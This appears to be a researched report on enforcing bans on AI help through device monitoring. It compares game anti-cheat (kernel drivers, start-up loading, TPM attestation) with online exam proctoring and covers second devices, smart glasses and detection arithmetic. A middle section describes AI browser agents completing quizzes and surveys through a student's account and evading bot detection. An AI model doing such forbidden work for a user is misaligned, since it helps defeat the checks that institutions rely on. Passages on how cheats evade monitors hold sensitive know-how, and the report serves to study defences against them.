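# Enforcing bans on AI use by monitoring people's devices: the record of anti-cheat and online proctoring

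## Device monitoring and the bans it is meant to enforce

Some universities, game companies and employers forbid people to use AI or other software help for particular tasks. Such a rule is hard to enforce on someone who works alone at a computer. One way to enforce it is to install monitoring software on the person's computer. Online game companies have run such programs since about 2000, and universities adopted them in large numbers for remote exams in 2020.

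A graduate computing course at the Georgia Institute of Technology has a typical exam ban. Georgia Tech's *Exam Rules & Policies* allow notes, books and ordinary web searches during a remote exam of three to four hours, but prohibit ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Perplexity and any other tool that takes a description of the problem and returns a solution. A commercial service, Honorlock or Proctortrack, records the session by webcam, and course staff review whatever the service marks as suspicious.

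Riot Games bans aimbots, programs that aim a player's weapon automatically, from its team shooter Valorant. Its Vanguard program runs on the player's PC to keep such software out. This has become harder over time. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of 11 popular shooters, describes newer aimbots that imitate a human player's movements to avoid detection.

Employers may ban public AI tools because whatever employees type into them leaves the organisation. In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled the built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026) reported that the IT department could not guarantee the security of data that people upload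 to AI companies' servers. The measure was narrower than a ban on all chatbots. For personal devices, the Parliament only urged similar precautions, according to Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices*.

In security engineering, an endpoint is a device that a person uses directly, such as a laptop, phone or gaming PC. Device monitoring, or endpoint surveillance, uses software or hardware on an endpoint to observe what happens there and report it to whoever enforces a rule. Anti-cheat monitors devices used for online games, and online proctoring monitors those used for remote exams. Proctoring also uses a camera, a microphone and sometimes a live human proctor. It often includes a lockdown browser, which blocks other programs and websites during the exam.

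Two other ways of enforcing a ban on AI don't involve monitoring the user's device. One is to run an AI-text detector on the finished essay or answer, without observing how the person produced it. The other is server-side enforcement, which applies the rule on the computers of the game company, the exam provider or the AI company. Michael VanKuipers, a former cheat developer who joined Riot's anti-cheat team, says that in League of Legends, Riot's servers don't send a player's computer information about opponents that the player doesn't need, so a cheat on that computer can't reveal it. A chatbot company that refused to answer questions from a live exam would also be enforcing the exam's rule on its own servers. Alangari and Alharbi (2025), who reviewed 88 papers for *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, report that server-side methods in games are less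 intrusive but give limited insight into the player's machine, while the most privileged software on the device can observe a great deal but creates risks to privacy and stability.

### The owner as adversary

Antivirus software serves the interests of the computer's owner. The threat comes from outside, and the design can assume that the person at the keyboard will not help an attacker get in. *SafeGuard* (2026), a design for protecting an organisation's computers, states this assumption explicitly. It covers known malicious applications and outsiders who intercept or forge messages between a computer and the central server. It excludes a privileged attacker who is physically present and has already taken over the operating system or firmware, because that attacker could bypass the monitoring program entirely.

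A student or player who wants to break the rule starts out close to that excluded position. The machine is at home, and its owner has the administrator's password and wants the forbidden program to run. Researchers call this adversary a man-at-the-end attacker, which *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) defines as someone who fully controls the system on which the attacked software runs.

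Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* that the defender cannot rely on any other service on the device, since the attacker controls those too. The defender is left with protections inside its own software and help from remote servers. Practical protections, such as scrambling the code so that it is hard to read, therefore aim to delay an attack and make it not worth the effort, rather than stop it for good. It is hard to establish how long a given protection will delay an attack. Schrittwieser reviewed 571 papers on code scrambling and found no generally accepted method for measuring its strength, which is a reason for caution about any vendor's claim that its monitor is robust.

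Software on a PC also runs at different levels of control. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows gives each one its own area of memory and a program needs the right permissions to look into another's. The core of the operating system and its device drivers run in kernel mode, with far fewer restrictions. They share a single memory space, so one faulty driver can crash the whole machine. Riot Games' */dev/null*, the post announcing the company's own kernel driver, explains that a monitor in user mode has to rely on Windows for information about what else is happening on the machine. A cheat in kernel mode can intercept the monitor's request and alter the answer, so that the monitor reports a clean computer.

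Few cheaters could build such a thing themselves, so Collins and colleagues describe a weaker attacker, who runs an unaltered copy of Windows without kernel privileges and downloads a cheat that somebody else wrote. The anti-cheat program should win in theory, because it can carry Microsoft's signature and run in the kernel. Yet the researchers found cheats on sale for all 11 games, partly because cheat developers exploit flaws in drivers that Microsoft has already signed.

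An exam candidate can also get answers from a second device, meaning any unmonitored phone, computer or wearable through which AI help can reach the person. The monitoring software on the laptop then has nothing to detect. Exam rules try to prevent this by controlling the room. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, a law school admission test, bars remote candidates from using wearable technology and "embedded artificial intelligence-assisted technology" in its candidate agreement (LSAC, 2026). Candidates must keep their phones switched off, face down and out of arm's reach, and a proctor may order a scan of the room at any time.

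### Preventing, detecting and deterring

People who defend device monitoring often don't distinguish between prevention, detection and deterrence. Prevention makes the forbidden act impossible or difficult, as when a lockdown browser stops a chatbot window from opening. Detection identifies the act while it is happening or afterward, so that someone can respond. Deterrence discourages people from trying, and it depends on how likely they think they are to be caught and what penalty they expect.

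VanKuipers names the same three aims for Riot and explains why the company changed its priorities among them. For years most studios let cheaters play a few games, spotted their abnormal behaviour and then removed them. That worked to some extent, but honest players kept meeting cheaters while the evidence accumulated. Riot therefore put more effort into prevention, for instance by encrypting the game's code to make it harder for cheat developers to study. Late detection does less harm to an exam board, provided that the evidence is good enough to act on. A candidate's AI use does not spoil the exam for the person at the next desk in the way an aimbot spoils a match, and the board can still cancel a score afterwards.

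A flag is a monitoring system's mark of a possible violation, made before anyone has judged it. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the system catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags. The base rate is the share of all monitored people who break the rule. An institution needs all three figures to work out how many of the people it has flagged are guilty.

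In everyday usage, "false positive" has a looser meaning, which can mislead. Georgia Tech tells its students that many permitted acts raise flags, including making noise, looking at notes and leaving the camera's view. It also says on the same page that the course has used proctoring services for years "without false positives". By the definition above, a flag for looking at permitted notes is a false positive. The staff presumably mean that their own review has never led them to accuse an innocent student. That claim about the reviewers is hard to verify because nobody has an independent record of who cheated.

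Deterrence is the aim most easily overlooked. Alangari and Alharbi, for example, divide the goals of anti-cheat into prevention and detection, and treat account bans as a step that follows detection. But the threat of a ban can also deter players who have not cheated yet. Banned players can lose their progress in the game, and Collins and colleagues note that many systems record serial numbers from the computer's components so that these players cannot simply return under a new name.

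Monitoring can deter cheating without making it impossible. In *Examining the Examiners*, Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021) surveyed 102 students who had taken proctored online exams, and 61% agreed that they could still cheat if they wanted to. The sample was small and came from volunteers on Reddit and a paid survey site. Taken at face value, the figure is evidence against proctoring as prevention but not as deterrence, because a student who sees a way to cheat may still think the risk too high. Similarly, anti-cheat has not kept game cheats off the market, but cheats for the better-defended games cost more.

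### How the two fields developed

Early anti-cheat programs searched the player's computer for cheating software. PunkBuster, announced in September 2000, scanned the machine's memory, and Valve, the company behind Counter-Strike, released its own system in 2002. Cheat developers learned to hide their software, and from the mid-2000s anti-cheat companies moved theirs into the kernel. By late 2023, six of the 11 shooters that Collins and colleagues examined used a kernel-mode system that started with the game. Four had less protection, including Battlefield 1, which ran no separate anti-cheat on the player's machine. Valorant went furthest with its Vanguard driver, released in 2020, which loaded when the computer started and kept running whether or not anyone was playing. This brought complaints about security and privacy. Riot Games had an obvious interest in defending the design, but the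 researchers' own tests also found that the most effective defences ran in the kernel from start-up. GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026) explains that since 24 June 2026, League of Legends players can have Vanguard start with the game and shut down afterwards if their PCs run a recent version of Windows 11 and pass Riot's security checks. Microsoft is testing a feature that reports a PC's security status to applications such as the game launcher Battle.net, with a wider release planned for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026). The operating system may therefore take over some of the checking from the game company's driver.

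Online proctoring existed before the Covid-19 pandemic but became common when campuses closed. Balash and colleagues counted user reviews of eight proctoring extensions for the Chrome browser and found 292 from 2018 and 2019 together and a total of 2,348 by the end of 2020. Reviews are a rough measure of use, particularly when so many are angry, and the average rating had fallen to 1.02, where 1 is the minimum. In a 2020 poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, more than half of institutions were using remote proctoring and another 23% were planning or considering it. An instructor or institution had required the proctoring in 97% of the exams that the survey covered, so students seldom had a say. In 2026 some large testing bodies pulled back. ACCA, a global accountancy body, moved its scheduled exams into test centres from March, except in countries where it has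 none. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards could not keep up with cheating methods, especially those based on AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. The LSAT followed in August for broader reasons, with exceptions for some medical needs and for extreme hardship in reaching a centre. Krinsky, writing for LSAC in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, discusses test security in general and does not mention AI. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* connects the change with events in mainland China the year before.

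Anti-cheat and online proctoring offer different evidence about enforcing a ban on AI. Most game cheats contain no AI. A wallhack, which shows opponents through solid walls, reads their positions from the game's memory, and an ordinary aimbot uses the same kind of data. The record of anti-cheat therefore shows how well monitoring software works on a machine whose owner is trying to defeat it, how much it costs and how intrusive it is. It shows much less about whether a monitor can recognise help from a chatbot. A game cheat has to read the game's data and often has to send commands back within fractions of a second, which anti-cheat software can look for. A chatbot needs only the exam question, which a student can photograph with a phone. The difference is not absolute, because Riot has also encountered cheaters who use special hardware to copy a game's memory to a separate computer.

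Online proctoring has been used to enforce bans on AI itself, but only in recent exams. The students Balash and colleagues surveyed in late 2020 took their exams two years before the release of ChatGPT, when the worry was forbidden notes, websites and help from other people. The ban has also become harder to state. Georgia Tech lets students read the AI summary above Google's search results, but forbids them to paste in exam text to produce one, and forbids Google's interactive AI Mode altogether. A monitor that records only which website a student visited could not tell these acts apart.

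Workplace monitoring doesn't closely resemble either anti-cheat or online proctoring. An employer's ban applies throughout the working day, while an exam lasts a few hours and a game session ends when the player stops. The employer usually controls the work laptop, which removes much of the man-at-the-end problem, where the person being monitored controls the device. But employees can still use their own phones.

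## Defining the ban and listing the routes by which AI help arrives

Software on a laptop can record which programs are running, which websites are open and whether a setting is on or off, but not where a student got an idea. A bare "no AI" rule is about where the idea came from, so anyone who wants to enforce it by monitoring devices must first restate it in terms of programs, settings and devices.

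### Writing a rule that software can check

The US military's security requirements for Mac computers oblige administrators to turn off Writing Tools, a macOS feature that rewrites text with AI, because sending text to AI on outside servers risks a loss of data. The rule, reproduced in STIG-A-View's *The macOS system must disable Apple Intelligence Writing Tools*, is very easy to check. A short command reads one stored setting, and any result other than "false" is a violation. But the rule covers only this feature, so an employee can still paste the same text into a chatbot's website.

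Ordinary software now includes many AI features that users didn't seek out. Apple Intelligence summarises notifications and connects the voice assistant Siri to ChatGPT, though the owner can switch it off on each device, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*. The University of Missouri System's guide to exam security, *AI testing threats and countermeasures*, lists Google's Help Me Write, Google Lens and Gemini in the Chrome browser among the tools that appeared in 2025. A list of forbidden programs doesn't work well against such features because they are built into the browser or the operating system, and the exam needs both.

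The alternative is to list what candidates may use and shut down everything else. Apple's *What’s new in assessment on macOS* (2026) explains how exam software can close every program except itself, approved companion programs and the processes the Mac needs to run. The software can also prevent the exam from starting unless an institution manages the Mac and only one account is signed in.

Apple also recommends considering features that few people would call AI, such as dictation, which spells words correctly, and AutoFill, which can insert notes that the student stored earlier. Whether to ban them depends on what the exam tests: dictation supplies the answers in a spelling test but is almost no help in a test of historical argument. Apple advises developers to restrict only what the exam requires and to retest their software on every trial release of macOS, since an update can break it.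 An approved list suits a closed exam, but it would be of little use to a course like Georgia Tech's, where students may search the web, and even less to an office.

The same list can't apply to everyone, because some students need assistive software. On a Mac in exam mode, accessibility features that are already on keep working by default, but exam software can bar individual ones. Apple suggests barring them for students without an approved need, because some can store content that the user has written. The monitoring system therefore needs a record of which features each student may use, and so does anyone who handles an accusation.

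A case at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand shows how this can go wrong. RNZ's *Neurodivergent student quits University of Canterbury after being accused of cheating* (2025) describes a student with Asperger's syndrome and ADHD who had permission to use a computer for spell-checking. Two supervisors reported that he opened an internet page twice during a closed-book exam. He said a link in the word processor must have opened it by accident. The official who first met him about the allegation had no access to his disability information. The university cleared him about six weeks after the exam, and he gave up his degree. The case did not involve AI or monitoring software, but a software log would have left the same problem because it would have recorded that a page opened, not why. The university could have avoided the dispute by cutting off the internet on that computer.

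Rules that allow some AI use are even harder to monitor. If students may use ChatGPT to correct grammar but not to draft an argument, seeing ChatGPT on a student's screen doesn't show whether the student broke the rule. A monitor would have to read the prompts, which is far more intrusive than checking a list of programs. A teacher can avoid this by splitting the work into a session with AI and a session without it. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* suggests that teachers who permit AI for some purposes consider explicitly banning agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task by themselves. Otherwise a student could plausibly read "AI allowed" as permission to have an agent complete the quiz.

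For physical devices, a ban on possession is the easiest rule to enforce because exam supervisors don't have to prove that anyone used the device. University of Helsinki's *The same rules apply for smart glasses as for other technical devices* (2026) treats wearing smart glasses in an exam like having a phone, and the university is adding them to its guidelines by name to remove any doubt. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University bans devices by function, including anything that can communicate, store data, scan or take pictures. A functional definition covers products that don't exist yet, but supervisors still have to recognise them. JCQ's *Unauthorised Items poster* (2026), which UK exam boards require outside every exam room, names smart glasses and also bans all "storage or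 web-enabled devices".

Smart glasses can have prescription lenses, so taking them away may leave a student unable to read the exam paper. The University of Central Florida advises its teachers to tell students in advance to bring ordinary glasses on test days. Some students may also depend on the electronics, for example to provide live captions. *AI Smart Glasses and the Future of Academic Integrity*, by Eaton, Kumar and colleagues, argues against treating AI glasses simply as cheating devices.

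### Six routes

The simplest route is a chatbot in a browser tab or an extension that adds AI to the exam page. Software on the monitored device can in principle detect both by reading the addresses of open pages and the list of installed extensions. An AI panel built into the browser is harder to notice because no separate program starts, and the exam software may have to disable the feature instead of looking for it.

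An agent in the browser can open the quiz, read the questions, choose the answers and submit them. Brown, who directs Colorado State University's academic integrity program, warns that AI browsers can ace exams in Canvas, a widely used learning platform, from a simple text prompt. Software on the laptop could in principle recognise the agent's program, and a lockdown browser could stop it from running. Agents are harder to detect from the learning platform. Blackboard, which makes a rival to Canvas, explains in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that an agent works through the student's own account, so its clicks look like the student's. It concludes that no platform can reliably detect agents by itself, and McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* also calls their activity undetectable.

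That may be slightly too pessimistic. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and a group of people booking flights, shopping and taking part in a forum on a specially built website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people. The researchers' system detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a web security company, detected one. The results in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) are less encouraging, as three classifiers built to distinguish humans from bots misclassified between 30.0% and 39.1% of agents as human. A multiple-choice exam also involves hardly any typing, so there may be less behaviour to analyse.

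Blackboard would prefer the companies that make agents to attach a cryptographic signature to each request, so that a platform could identify it. This would work only for agents whose makers cooperate, and a student could pick another. Examiners also can't count on the agent to refuse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments from February 2026 in which agents tried to fill in online surveys. On the baseline versions, Claude finished 14 of 20 attempts, Perplexity 19 and Gemini none. In a further 30 attempts, Perplexity finished only seven, and it always selected an answer beginning "I cannot guarantee that I will not use AI". An agent can also run on another computer, because it needs only the student's login. Monitoring the laptop then helps only if the exam can't be opened on any other device.

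A separate program can draw answers over the screen. United Nations University's *The New Arms Race*, a guide to fraud in job interviews, warns that an interviewer viewing a candidate's shared screen may see a clean desktop while the candidate reads AI answers on it. Software that can access the computer's list of running programs has a better chance of finding the overlay. The guide takes this point from a vendor of such software, but the reasoning is sound as long as the program is listed under a recognisable name, which cheat developers have good reason to prevent.

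A remote helper is a person elsewhere who receives the questions and sends back answers, perhaps from a chatbot. If the helper watches or controls the laptop through remote-access software, monitoring software can detect that program or its connection, but it can't detect help given by phone.

If a candidate uses a second device, usually a phone, the monitoring software on the laptop has nothing to observe. The proctoring company Honorlock tries to get around this by planting decoy web pages that contain exam questions. If a candidate searches for a question on a phone and opens a decoy, Honorlock can match the phone's internet address to the exam session. A candidate who sends a photograph of the question to a chatbot may never open a decoy.

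Smart glasses and earpieces are second devices that a person wears. The glasses can film the question and display the answer in front of the eye, and an earpiece can read the answer aloud. They normally connect to a phone, so software on the laptop can't detect them either. Only a camera or a person in the room might notice something.

The University of Missouri rates five of these threats under six exam set-ups. "In-seat" means students take the exam in a classroom. LockDown Browser is a commercial product, and Browserguard is a setting in Honorlock's proctoring service.

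| Exam set-up | AI plugins | Browser-based tools | Agents | Covert use, e.g. of a phone | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-seat, paper | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| In-seat, Canvas | Vulnerable | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| In-seat, LockDown Browser | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
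| Online, Canvas | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Online, LockDown Browser | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Online, Honorlock with Browserguard | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |

"Defeats" means the set-up should completely prevent access to the tool. "Makes difficult" means it should significantly reduce use, although the university adds that how hard the tool is for a proctor to spot could vary widely. "Vulnerable" means detection is unlikely in many cases. These ratings are the university's judgements, and it gives no test results. The university contradicts the table in its written summary, where it says the online lockdown browser makes phones and glasses difficult to use. The table is more believable here, because a lockdown browser by itself does not watch the room. The table also leaves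 out overlay programs and remote helpers.

No exam set-up, including paper in a classroom, can be said to "defeat" the use of phones or smart glasses. The word also seems too strong for an exam taken at home on a computer the student controls, because determined owners have often got past protective software on their own machines.

### What a second device does to the catch rate

A vendor may report how much AI use its software catches on the laptop. The institution needs to know how much it catches of all AI use, which is a smaller number:

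**overall sensitivity = share of AI use that passes through the monitored device × sensitivity there**

Suppose that 90% of the AI use in an exam passes through the monitored laptops and the software catches 40% of that. Overall sensitivity is then 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%. Even flawless software on the laptops could catch no more than 90%, because the rest of the AI use bypasses them. The 90% and 40% are illustrative, and a real institution would struggle to measure either.

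The share of AI use that passes through the laptops can change, because people respond to monitoring. Suppose the university buys better software, which catches 80% of AI use on the laptops, and two-thirds of the students who used AI there hear about it and switch to phones. Only 30% of AI use would then pass through the laptops, and overall sensitivity would be 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. The university would catch less than before, even though the software's detection rate on laptops had doubled. To catch more than before, it would need over 45% of AI use to stay on the laptops, which is half the original share.

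A camera or a proctor adds some chance of detecting AI use outside the laptop. If they catch 10% of second-device use, overall sensitivity is 37% at the start (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.10) and 31% after the switch (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10). Sensitivity still falls, but by less than it would if no one watched the room.

Some students may also give up on AI instead of switching to a phone, and overall sensitivity is a poor measure of this deterrent effect. Of 100 instances of AI use, again leaving out the camera, the university initially catches 36 and misses 64. If 60 of them move to phones after the upgrade, it catches 24 and misses 76. But if 30 move to phones and the other 30 never happen, it catches 24 of the remaining 70 and misses 46. Overall sensitivity is then about 34%, slightly below the original 36%, but undetected AI use has fallen by more than a quarter. An institution that defends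 monitoring as a deterrent therefore needs evidence about how many students give up on AI and how many switch to phones. Switching is easy for anyone taking an exam at home with a phone in the next room.

### Wearables in the exam hall

Wearables can bring AI help into an exam hall even when candidates have no laptops and an invigilator is looking for phones. In September 2026, Luka Forman of the broadcaster RNZ reported that an invigilator at the University of Auckland had noticed a student wearing smart glasses in a test, after an announcement had expressly forbidden them. The university took the glasses away, let the student finish and later imposed a penalty that it would not disclose. Ulrich Speidel, who teaches computer science there, said that invigilators can look for broad hinges or a large bridge and put masking tape over the cameras of prescription pairs. His department has mostly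 moved to pen-and-paper tests with randomised multiple-choice questions, so that students sit different tests from their neighbours. This makes copying harder, but a student wearing AI glasses can still get answers to any version the glasses can read.

Cases similar to Auckland's have been reported elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) mentions an applicant to a Taiwanese medical school whose glasses gave off heat, and people in South Korea who were caught with smart glasses in English tests in May. *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (Jha, 2026) describes a University of Sydney investigation into claims that miniature cameras had recorded exam content for distribution online. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most known cases came to light by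 "happenstance". If he is right, the number of known cases is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

Opinions differ on how good the devices are. In a controlled test in 2025, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used AI glasses to answer an undergraduate exam and scored 92.5%, which would have placed them in the top five of more than 100 students. The score doesn't show whether a student could use the glasses without being caught. Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026), by Corbin's team, concedes that wearable AI is neither widespread nor very capable yet, but notes that seven million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses sold in the previous year. A light on the Meta glasses shows when they are recording, but Forman reports that a US journalist found dozens of services offering to disable it for about $100.

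Corbin and his colleagues think that banning wearables is futile. In Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026), they argue that an unenforceable rule creates an "enforcement illusion", in which a university goes on describing its exams as free of AI without good grounds. Corbin also objects to enforcement that would involve questioning whether a student really needs hearing aids or what is under a religious headdress. He proposes that universities stop relying on exams. The argument about evidence is strong, since a ban on glasses doesn't prove that nobody wore any. But a ban can still deter some candidates, because invigilators still recognise some glasses and JCQ's poster warns that candidates can lose the whole qualification for possession.

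England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is trying to make exam halls more secure. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* counts 5,025 cases of student malpractice in the main school exams of summer 2025, of which 2,225 (44.3%) involved phones and other communication devices. That is about one detected device case for every 620 students. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (18 November 2026), the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told exam boards to ensure that, by the summer 2027 exams, relevant staff, including invigilators where appropriate, are trained to spot and respond to the misuse of wearables. He added that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone" and gave the boards until the end of November to propose further measures.

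## Placing the monitor on the device

Even when AI help passes through the monitored laptop, the monitoring software may miss it because of where the software runs. A web page, for example, can't read what other programs are doing. A monitor that runs deeper in the system can detect more, but the user must give it more access.

### From the web page to the kernel

An exam website can monitor students without installing anything. Its scripts can record typing, pasting and mouse movements on the exam page, and when a student switches to another tab or window. But browsers keep websites separate, so these records don't show whether the student opened ChatGPT or answered a message. The website can't block either, though it can end the attempt.

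A browser extension can read the addresses of other open tabs and close a chatbot's page if the student grants it permission. It normally cannot access programs outside the browser. A lockdown browser blocks those programs as well, which makes it unsuitable for office work.

A monitoring program in user mode can list the other programs running, read their window titles and look at their network connections. But Windows supplies this information, and a cheat in the kernel can falsify it. A kernel driver can inspect memory and other drivers much more directly. The Rutgers University course notes *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming* explain that such a driver can have Windows notify it whenever a program starts or loads new code. It can also stop other programs from changing the game's memory.

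The table adds two further positions: a kernel driver that loads when the computer starts, and checks that rely on a security chip.

| Position | Can read | Can block | Cannot detect | Requires from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Activity on the page; switches away from it | Actions on its own page | What happens in other tabs and programs | Only a browser |
| Browser extension | Addresses and content of other tabs | Websites | Most programs outside the browser | Installation and broad permissions |
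| Lockdown browser | Other running programs | Other programs and websites | Programs that tampered system software conceals | Installation; no normal use of the computer during the exam |
| User-mode program | Programs, windows, files, network connections | Programs without higher privileges | Anything that a cheat in the kernel conceals | Installation, often with the administrator's password |
| Kernel driver | Memory of all programs; other drivers | Access to the game's memory; unwanted drivers | Tampering that left no trace before the driver loaded | Trust in the company; some risk of crashes |
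| Kernel driver from start-up | The same, and every driver that loads later | Flawed drivers, before a cheat can use them | Some tampering before Windows starts; some external hardware | A driver that is always running |
| Security-chip checks | A record of the software that started | Entry to the game or exam, through the server | Most of what happens afterward | Recent hardware with the right settings |

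None of these positions helps against a phone or smart glasses, and the deeper ones add less against AI than against game cheats. An extension can detect a chatbot in a browser tab as well as a kernel driver can. The driver helps when someone tampers with Windows to hide a program, such as an answer overlay. Whether an exam needs one depends on how many candidates would tamper with Windows themselves or buy software that does it for them.

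### The parts of an anti-cheat system

Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, assess how closely four widely used anti-cheat systems resemble rootkits, which are malware that hides deep in the operating system. They describe how the systems work, drawing on analyses by security researchers and cheat developers who had taken the programs apart. Companies update these programs constantly, so some details may be out of date.

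The usual design puts three parts on the player's PC. In BattlEye, one of the four systems, a component inside the game has direct access to the game's memory and requests most of the scans. A kernel driver checks whether anything else on the PC is interfering. A background service connects both to BattlEye's server. A fourth part runs on the game company's server, where it monitors play and can issue bans.

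BattlEye's server also sends new checks to the PC during play, which makes it harder for a cheat developer to study them all in advance. After a suspicious result, it sends more checks to collect evidence and doesn't necessarily ban the player at once. Easy Anti-Cheat, a rival system owned by Epic Games, downloads the current driver and game component each time the game starts.

Easy Anti-Cheat verifies the game's files against a signed list of valid signatures. If a player has modified a file, the system allows only offline play. File checks are easy to build, but they are also easy to get around because a cheat can leave the files alone and alter the game's memory while it runs. Alangari and Alharbi reproduce ratings by Lehtonen, who gave file checks one point out of four for resistance to tampering and kernel drivers three, though these are one researcher's judgements.

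Anti-cheat systems therefore scan memory too. BattlEye compares the contents of the game's memory with patterns from known cheats, as antivirus software does with viruses. It also looks for executable code that doesn't belong to any component it recognises, which can expose a cheat that nobody has catalogued yet.

BattlEye checks the names and locations of running programs against a blocklist. It also looks for network connections to companies that sell cheats, because many paid cheats must stay connected to confirm that the customer has paid. An exam monitor could similarly look for connections to AI companies' servers, where most chatbots run, but an AI model running on the student's laptop would make no such connection.

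Other drivers need separate checks because they run with the same privileges as the anti-cheat driver. Easy Anti-Cheat records which drivers load and blocks some of them, including two from legitimate diagnostic tools. The systems also test whether the game is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cheat could manipulate from outside. One of BattlEye's tests pauses for one second and measures how much time has passed on the game's clock. It reports anything over 1.2 seconds, which may indicate a virtual machine or a cheat that speeds up the game.

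Easy Anti-Cheat recognises a banned player's PC by a combination of its network adapters, disks, motherboard, graphics card and other features. Dorner and Klausner say that a skilled person can fake all of these with considerable effort. A security chip is a stronger identifier, because the manufacturer puts a unique key in each one. A university already knows who its students are, so hardware identifiers would be less useful to it, though they could confirm that a student took an exam on a registered laptop.

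### Why Vanguard loads at start-up

If the anti-cheat driver loads only when the game starts, a cheat can enter the kernel first through a flawed driver and then remove that driver, leaving little for the anti-cheat software to find. Phillip Koskinas, who leads Riot's anti-cheat work, discusses this "Who Loads First?" problem in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, his June 2026 account of Vanguard.

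Riot responded by loading Vanguard's driver when Windows starts. The driver has a list of the flawed drivers that cheaters use most. If one of them loads, Vanguard shuts down and the player can't start the game. If Vanguard is still running when the player opens the game, Riot can conclude that none of the listed drivers has loaded since start-up. Vanguard's driver can check for these drivers without contacting a server.

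Koskinas argues that guarding the routes into the kernel works better than looking for individual cheats. People can now make cheats with AI coding agents, and some of these programs have only one user, so a blocklist of known cheats is of little use against them.

He also describes loading at start-up as unique to Vanguard, but Dorner and Klausner found that the driver of FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, also loaded at start-up. They report that FACEIT's driver constantly collected data about other drivers and programs and sent it to the company when the player opened FACEIT's software. Riot Games' *A message about Vanguard from our security & privacy teams* states that Vanguard's driver neither collects nor sends information about the computer. PC Gamer's *Valorant's always-on anti-cheat system is 'an important tool'* reports that Riot also gave most of the work to a component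 that runs only during play. Two drivers that load at start-up can therefore differ greatly in what they record, although ordinary players cannot easily verify what a company tells them about this.

### Remote attestation step by step

Xbox Wire's *Building a trusted gaming future* (2025) points out that cheaters often switch off Windows' own protections. A program on the PC could check whether those protections are on, but a cheat could falsify the result. Remote attestation avoids relying on that program. A security chip in the PC signs a report of which software the PC started with, and a distant server checks the report. On most PCs this chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate part or built into the processor.

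The process has six steps:

1. The PC's firmware, which runs before Windows, checks the signatures of the software that will start Windows. This is Secure Boot. The firmware has a list of trusted signatures and a list of revoked ones, and Microsoft's *Secure boot* explains that the revoked list takes precedence.
2. Before each piece of start-up software runs, the software already running calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It sends this measurement to the TPM.
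3. The TPM combines the new measurement with the value already in one of its registers, which are small areas of memory inside the chip.
4. The server sends the PC a fresh random number.
5. The TPM signs a report containing the register values and the random number. It uses a private key that can't leave the chip.
6. The server verifies the signature and the number, compares the measurements with what it expects, and then admits the PC or refuses it.

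The calculation in the third step is

**new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ new measurement)**

where ‖ means that the TPM joins the two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating a hash. If a PC loads program A and then program B, the final value depends on both programs and on their order. If a cheat loads between them, the final value is different. The cheat can't undo this, because software can read a register or add to it but can't set it to a chosen value, as Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains. The PC also sends a log of the individual measurements, so that the server can work out which one was wrong.

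The random number stops a cheater from sending an old report made when the PC was clean. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) presents a system for Linux games in which the number expires after 30 seconds. The server can also demand a certificate issued by the chip's manufacturer, so a program imitating a TPM can't pass.

Secure Boot alone does little to restrain the owner of a PC. Microsoft notes that an authorised user who is physically present can change Secure Boot's lists of signatures in the firmware menus, and at home that user is the owner. Attestation can detect the change because the TPM's measurements cover those lists. In TPM-Attest, a PC with an unauthorised signing key no longer matches the values the server recorded when the player enrolled, so the server rejects it.

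Gedela and Yaswanth ran 500 sessions with five kinds of tampering, such as altered game files and simulated chips, and their system detected the tampering in all 500. Since every session involved tampering, the result doesn't show how often the system would reject an honest player. In a separate test of six attacks on a running demonstration game, the system blocked four. As the researchers had predicted, the other two succeeded because they changed the game's memory after the game had started, when the system no longer measures it. The first check took 15 seconds and later ones about three, which would be acceptable before an exam.

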